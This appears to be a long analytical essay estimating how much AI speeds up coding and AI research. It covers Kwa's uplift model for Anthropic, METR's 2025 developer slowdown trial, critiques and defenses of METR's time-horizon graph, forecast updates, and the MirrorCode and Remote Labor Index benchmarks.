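Demirer and colleagues' elasticity estimate of 0.25 fits poorly with this reasoning. If that elasticity applied to Anthropic's researchers, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast, and researchers would spend less than 2% of their time on it. The two elasticities aren't quite the same, since one concerns stages of software production and the other activities in research. Kwa concludes that code and other work can't be strong complements at Anthropic. But the increase in code could mean that researchers write a lot of code that isn't worth their time, in which case the model overestimates uplift.

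AI probably also speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. Kwa modeled this by assuming, for example, that if AI makes low-stakes coding 27 times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding only three times as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 for plausible shares of low-stakes work.

### Longer code, low-value code and poor use of time

An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in working software. Kwa compared code from METR's early-2025 trial by ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. With AI allowed, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as without it (95% confidence interval). Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or features. The trial's original analysis found no statistically significant increase in code, so the range is only a rough guide, and current models may write differently.

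The table applies the simple model to different assumptions about how much of Anthropic's new code is equivalent to the old.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in equivalent code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old code | 8.0 times | 2.8 |
| 1.22 times as long for the same function | 6.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.83 times as long (Kwa's central estimate) | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| 2.57 times as long | 3.1 times | 1.8 |
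| 1.5 times as long, and half of it worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 |

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Merged code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer Claude models aren't much wordier than the ones they replaced. But if people stop reading the code because there is so much of it, they may not notice it getting longer.

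Low-value code is harder to account for. METR's staff use AI to make things they wouldn't write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or a statistical analysis redone in full for one quick check. Kwa guesses that such code is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. It is probably worth something, because people choose to spend time on it. If AI lets someone write it 25 times as fast as by hand, they must expect it to be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes equally long to write by hand.

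The last row of the table is close to an objection from Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's trials. Rush thinks that wordier code and low-value code could together reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5 times as much real code. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but considers one company's line count too weak to support a confident estimate.

Poor use of time would undermine the model more directly, because Kwa assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. The developers in the 2025 trial kept using tools that slowed them down, and coding with AI can be fun. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, but that doesn't necessarily teach them which projects are worth doing. The extra code may also come largely from people who build products, which would increase the amount of code without speeding up research.

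Other assumptions make Kwa's figure too low. The model leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, which seems a reasonable guess, but the corrections for length and value are large enough that uplift could easily be below 2.

### From faster researchers to faster research

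Because research also needs computing power, Kwa converts researcher uplift into research speed with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speedup} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is researcher uplift and $C$ is the growth in computing power. With $C = 1$, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. In the Redwood model, which also counts larger training runs, the same uplift speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.5.

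In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate of 1.77. The company thought the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgment. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so it is unclear whether it and Kwa would agree on researcher uplift. In June, Anthropic reported that human review of code had become a bottleneck, which fits the GitHub results.

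Anthropic's position had changed by November. It wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

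In that assessment, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling in pace to AI. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed more than AI in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so research that depends more on judgment may have sped up less.

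### Lab speedups in forecasts

The AI Futures Project has made the speedup inside AI companies a central part of its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had earlier relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers, but found it hard to say how long a horizon would be enough. In August, they instead put the most weight on coding uplift and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

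Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and would be reached around May 2028. The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The trend could still be informative if people always overestimate by the same factor, but not if their enthusiasm grows with each new model.

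In November, Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts to include an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times, which they drew from METR's assessment. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then kept only their model's simulations that matched the new estimate. In the median one, AI that can replace a company's best human researchers arrives in February 2027. The date moves later if they also require an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because most simulations that reach 1.7 by November were growing faster than that.

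The figure for May is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate for about the same time. Under the formula with computing power held fixed, an acceleration of 1.2 corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.4, which requires only twice as much useful code in Kwa's simple model. Three quarters of Anthropic's eightfold increase would then have to be padding or code of little value. Either AI was speeding up research by a factor of more than 1.2 in the spring, or counts of merged code overstate AI's effect by far more than Kwa expects.

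The forecast also relies heavily on METR's assessment of a single company. If Anthropic's overall acceleration is 1.4, as METR estimates when it includes other companies' models, the part due to AI is about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also made an extrapolation that doesn't use METR's estimate. It is based on staff members' reports of their own uplift and gives a date of mid-2028. They think those reports may be too optimistic but that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

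## Whether the slowdown shows that benchmarks overstate progress

METR's 2025 slowdown is one of the most common reasons people give for distrusting AI benchmarks. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark score is the share of real tasks of a given length that an agent can do.
2. An agent that can do a large share of someone's tasks will save that person time.
3. AI cost the developers in METR's trial time.
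4. So benchmark scores overstate what AI can do.

Becker and colleagues reasonably drew a milder conclusion, calling the slowdown "some evidence that AI capabilities in the wild may be lower" than benchmarks suggest. The stronger argument fails because a benchmark score doesn't measure the share of real work an agent can do, and because an agent can do much of someone's work and still slow them down. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that scores were too high in early 2025, not that they were rising too fast.

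### What a benchmark score leaves out

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. METR uses self-contained tasks that programs can grade, and it bases each task's length on how long it takes people who have never seen the code.

Grading by tests makes AI look more useful than grading by review. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. In a January reply to common misreadings of time horizons (METR, 2026), Kwa explains that this gap is hard to close because AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively. Making test scores match real performance therefore requires more realistic tasks than the companies use in training.

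Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as whether the agent has to use a limited resource carefully or the environment changes while it works. The tasks longer than a minute had 3.2 of these features on average and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. At that rate, three more features would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 26%. This rough estimate may exaggerate the effect of messiness in general, because the researchers chose features they expected current models to struggle with.

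How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on its own pull requests, but this comes from only four tasks. One of them, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the code.

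METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the slowdown trial that averaged 78 minutes. The model's 50% time horizon is one hour. If its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, it should succeed on about 44% of 78-minute tasks. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. METR considers this substantial evidence that writing the core code for these tasks was no harder than completing METR's benchmark tasks of about an hour.

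If anything, the benchmark may have understated how often the agent would pass. The 78 minutes are experts' time, and newcomers might have needed 6.5 to 23 hours if METR's ratios apply to these projects. The horizon would then predict a success rate of only 6% to 17%. But the benchmark didn't predict that none of the 15 changes METR reviewed would be mergeable. For these tasks, the benchmark's definition of success was a bigger problem than its predicted success rate.

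### When handing over a task saves time

An agent with a high success rate can still slow its user down. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, and using AI takes $c$ minutes of prompting, waiting and reviewing. With probability $p$, the AI produces a usable draft that needs $r$ minutes of repair. Otherwise, the user throws the draft away and does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is

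$$c + p\,r + (1-p)\,T,$$

which is shorter than $T$ only if

$$c < p\,(T-r).$$

In METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $T$ was 78 minutes, $r$ was about 26 minutes, and $p$ was 38% if we count every draft that passed the tests as usable. The expected saving before overhead is 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes. If prompting, waiting and reviewing take longer than that, the agent slows its user down even though it gets more than a third of the tasks mostly right.

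The table shows the effect of a higher success rate if the overhead is 30 minutes and nothing else changes.

| Chance of a usable draft | Expected time with AI | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 88 minutes | +13% |
| 58% | 78 minutes | 0% |
| 80% | 66 minutes | −15% |
| 95% | 59 minutes | −25% |

The same agent switches from slowing work down to speeding it up when its success rate reaches 58%, so a moderate improvement in AI can reverse the result of a trial. But even if every draft passed the tests, the task would take 56 minutes, a saving of 28%. Larger gains would require less overhead or less repair, which test scores don't measure.

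The assumption that failed drafts are worthless is too pessimistic. METR estimated that the 15 drafts it reviewed needed an average of 42 minutes of repair, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed the tests. If users always repaired the draft instead of starting again, AI would save time as long as the overhead stayed below about 36 minutes. METR's reviewers had seen the human solution, so someone who hadn't would probably need longer to repair a draft.

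In the version where users discard failed drafts, an overhead of 35 minutes would reproduce the 19% slowdown. The trial's screen recordings suggest a smaller overhead. On tasks where they could use AI, developers spent about 13% of their time waiting, reviewing and cleaning up, or 12 minutes of a 93-minute task, plus additional time prompting. The model also leaves out that developers could use AI for only part of a task. So it shows that a 38% success rate is compatible with a slowdown, but not that the slowdown happened this way.

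The model also shows why experts gain less than newcomers from the same agent. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of correctly adding the comments to METR's ten files. A contractor who needs 93 minutes for the task would save time if the overhead were below 46 minutes, but for a maintainer who needs five minutes, the overhead would have to be below two and a half. In METR's test, reviewing an AI-written solution took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes and contractors eight. The maintainer would therefore lose time before counting the prompt, while the contractor would probably save over half an hour.

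The developers in METR's trial didn't have to use AI, but they overestimated how much it helped. Their slowdown therefore reflects their own misjudgment as well as the agent's limits. A benchmark that tests the agent alone can't measure that misjudgment.

### How both results could hold

Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggested several ways to reconcile the trial with the benchmarks. One hypothesis, which the trial did not measure, is that AI may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers can accept its work without spending much time checking it.

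Time horizons show how demanding such a standard would be. METR (2026) gives the length of task at which an agent succeeds with probability $p$ as

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the success curve. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, $\beta$ is about 0.86 and the 95% horizon is about a thirtieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its horizon of one hour, would then reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. To reach it on two-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 60 hours.

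These figures extend the curve beyond the range where METR trusts it. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no grading errors. Kwa also points out that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But saving time doesn't always require a 95% success rate. In the delegation example, 58% was enough because the user checked every draft anyway.

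Becker also suggested that handing part of a job to AI can make the rest harder. Suppose AI can do one step faster than a developer but can't do the next, which depends on knowing how the first was done. The developer then has to study the AI's work before continuing, and may finish sooner by doing both steps without AI. A benchmark that scores tasks separately would count the first step as a success. This extra work probably matters most for people like METR's participants, who ranked about third on average among their projects' contributors and already knew most of what they needed.

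The same models may also have performed better in the benchmarks than in the trial. METR puts considerable effort and computing power into getting agents to do well in its tests, and Cursor in early 2025 may not have gotten as much out of Claude. If so, the benchmark accurately measured what the model could do, but most users didn't have access to that performance.

### What one slowdown can show

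Two trials of the same model could find opposite effects if one recruited maintainers and the other newcomers. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how useful AI is to people working on unfamiliar or smaller projects. Becker, for instance, believes AI helped with his own work in smaller repositories.

The result also applies to only one generation of tools. AI tools could slow developers down in early 2025 and speed them up greatly a year later, even if benchmarks overstated AI's usefulness equally in both years.

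A single trial also can't show whether the overstatement is growing. That would take at least two comparable measurements at different times, and METR considers the data from its second trial unreliable.

### Too high or rising too fast

Suppose measured time horizons are too long by a factor of $k$, and $k$ stays the same over time. AI then reaches any given horizon later than the graph suggests, with a delay of

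$$D \log_2 k,$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. The table applies this to some of the differences METR measured.

| Overstatement of the horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 7 times (tests instead of maintainers' decisions) | 20 months | 11 months |
| 18 times (newcomers' times instead of experts', largest ratio) | 29 months | 17 months |

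A two-year delay matters a great deal to anyone planning for the near future, but the graph would still show the correct speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, AI would reach tasks as long as a working month 4.8 years after o1's release. That would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice as long.

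The graph would give the wrong speed of progress if $k$ changed over time. If horizons appear to double every seven months but the overstatement doubles every year, the true doubling time is about 17 months. This could happen if companies mainly improve their models on tasks that programs can grade. METR raised this possibility in August 2025, but also noted that agents were making decent progress on documentation and code quality, so those abilities could be behind without improving more slowly.

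The best direct evidence against a growing gap comes from messy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. But even those were fairly tidy compared with most jobs, and a program graded them all.

### Critics and defenders of the time-horizon graph

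Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes one of the strongest cases that the graph is unreliable. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people come from about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers from METR staff's professional networks. Participants earned more per task if they worked slowly, unless they won a bonus for being fastest. In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers. Witkin also points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks, though those tasks tend to be longer.

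Witkin argues that such errors could change the slope of the graph, although a common reply is that they affect only its level. About a third of the task groups that Witkin could identify in METR's main collection have public solutions, so models may have memorized some answers and not others. The right expertise might also reduce the time people need for long tasks much more than for short ones. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower.

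This is a good objection in principle, and METR's work on SWE-bench Verified contains a likely example. The benchmark's annotators labeled many issues as taking less than 15 minutes, which METR treated as about four minutes. When contractors tried four of these issues, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The labels for longer issues were roughly right. Underestimating only the easy issues makes weak models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues think the bad labels may explain the difference.

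It is less clear that errors in METR's own human times make progress look too fast. In METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, the contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on three tasks that took maintainers five minutes, but only 5.5 times as long on one that took them 20 minutes. If experts save proportionally more time on short tasks, their times would cover a wider range than newcomers' times, and progress measured with them would look faster. The time people spent reading instructions for short tasks also suggests that corrected times would make progress look faster. Four tasks are too few to settle this, but they don't support Witkin's guess that experts would save time mainly on long tasks.

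Kwa concedes much of the criticism of the level of the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

His defense is that the slope matters most and is much harder to get wrong. The longest of METR's tasks is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose people's times for the longest tasks are ten times too long compared with their times for the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. The longest task would then be only 1,000 times as long as the shortest, and a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine, but AI would still be improving exponentially. Kwa and colleagues also varied the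 human times at random and found that this made little difference to the trend. That partly answers Witkin's complaint that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in those times, though it doesn't cover errors that all go in the same direction.

This defense works better for the trend since 2019 than for the recent acceleration. The lengths of most of METR's longer tasks are estimates rather than times from successful human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR expanded its collection in January 2026, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend (METR, 2026).

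Two reanalyses also suggest that the level of METR's time horizons is far less certain than their upward direction. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. It also finds that four growth curves fit the data equally well. All four rise, but their forecasts differ widely. With steady exponential growth, it would be between mid-2031 and late 2033 that AI reaches tasks that would take a person 125 years, while with accelerating growth it could be as early as 2028.

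*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures AI against METR's human participants instead of against a fixed success rate. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 36 minutes, but the estimated date when AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026. The slowdown can't show which of these views is right, because they disagree mostly about rates of change and it measures usefulness at only one time.

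### Programs rebuilt from their behavior

By 2026, some evidence on long tasks did not depend on METR's graph. In April, METR announced results from MirrorCode, a benchmark it funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, describes the results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program any number of times and gets the program's documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI then runs hundreds or thousands of tests on the new version, including about a third that the agent hasn't seen. The agent solves the task only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

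Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on one rarely used command. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, AI models produced a perfect version of 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs at least once, and came within 1% on another four. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

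Overestimates of how long people would take are unlikely to explain these results. The estimate for gotree is rough, because nobody timed a person rebuilding it, but even if its low end of two weeks were 18 times too long, the task would still take a person over four hours. Memorization is a more serious concern, because the programs are open source and the models had probably seen their code in training. However, agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that they had memorized. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have helped but doesn't account for most of the results.

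MirrorCode is much weaker evidence about the kind of work METR's developers did. The original program is an unusually precise specification, since the agent can run it to answer any question about what the software should do. The agent also doesn't have to fit its work into existing code, and no maintainer reviews the result. Opus 4.7's version of gotree could therefore work almost perfectly and still be hard for anyone to maintain. The benchmark shows that AI can do very long tasks when the goal is clear and checkable, but AI could still be a poor assistant on a short task whose requirements are mainly in an expert's head.

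### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index addresses the weakness of automatic grading by having people judge the work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while leading models were already passing the tests on over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks cover different work, and the index isn't limited to programming, but anyone who used the coding score to predict how well agents do paid work in general would have greatly overestimated it.

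In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that human judges' ratings gave Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If recent training had mostly taught models to satisfy automatic graders, scores from human judges should have risen far less. This is probably the best evidence here against the claim that AI progress is largely an artifact of benchmark grading. It doesn't show that coding benchmarks measured the rate of progress correctly, because a score that starts near zero can multiply quickly and the projects vary so much.

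The delegation model suggests how much this change could matter to a user. Suppose a project takes 20 hours by hand, an acceptable result needs no repair and a failed one is worthless. If an agent has a 2.5% chance of success, trying it first saves time on average only if giving instructions and checking the result take less than half an hour. With a 41.3% chance, the limit is over eight hours. Those steps would rarely take that long, but the index doesn't record their length, so it can't be used to calculate how much time people would save.

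A model with strong benchmark results may not be able to do a particular organization's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in November. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of AI benchmarks, met the standard it expects of its employees. Those two models' index scores would mislead anyone who expected a model to replace an employee. But a model that falls short of that standard may still be useful, because fixing its draft may take less time than writing one from scratch.
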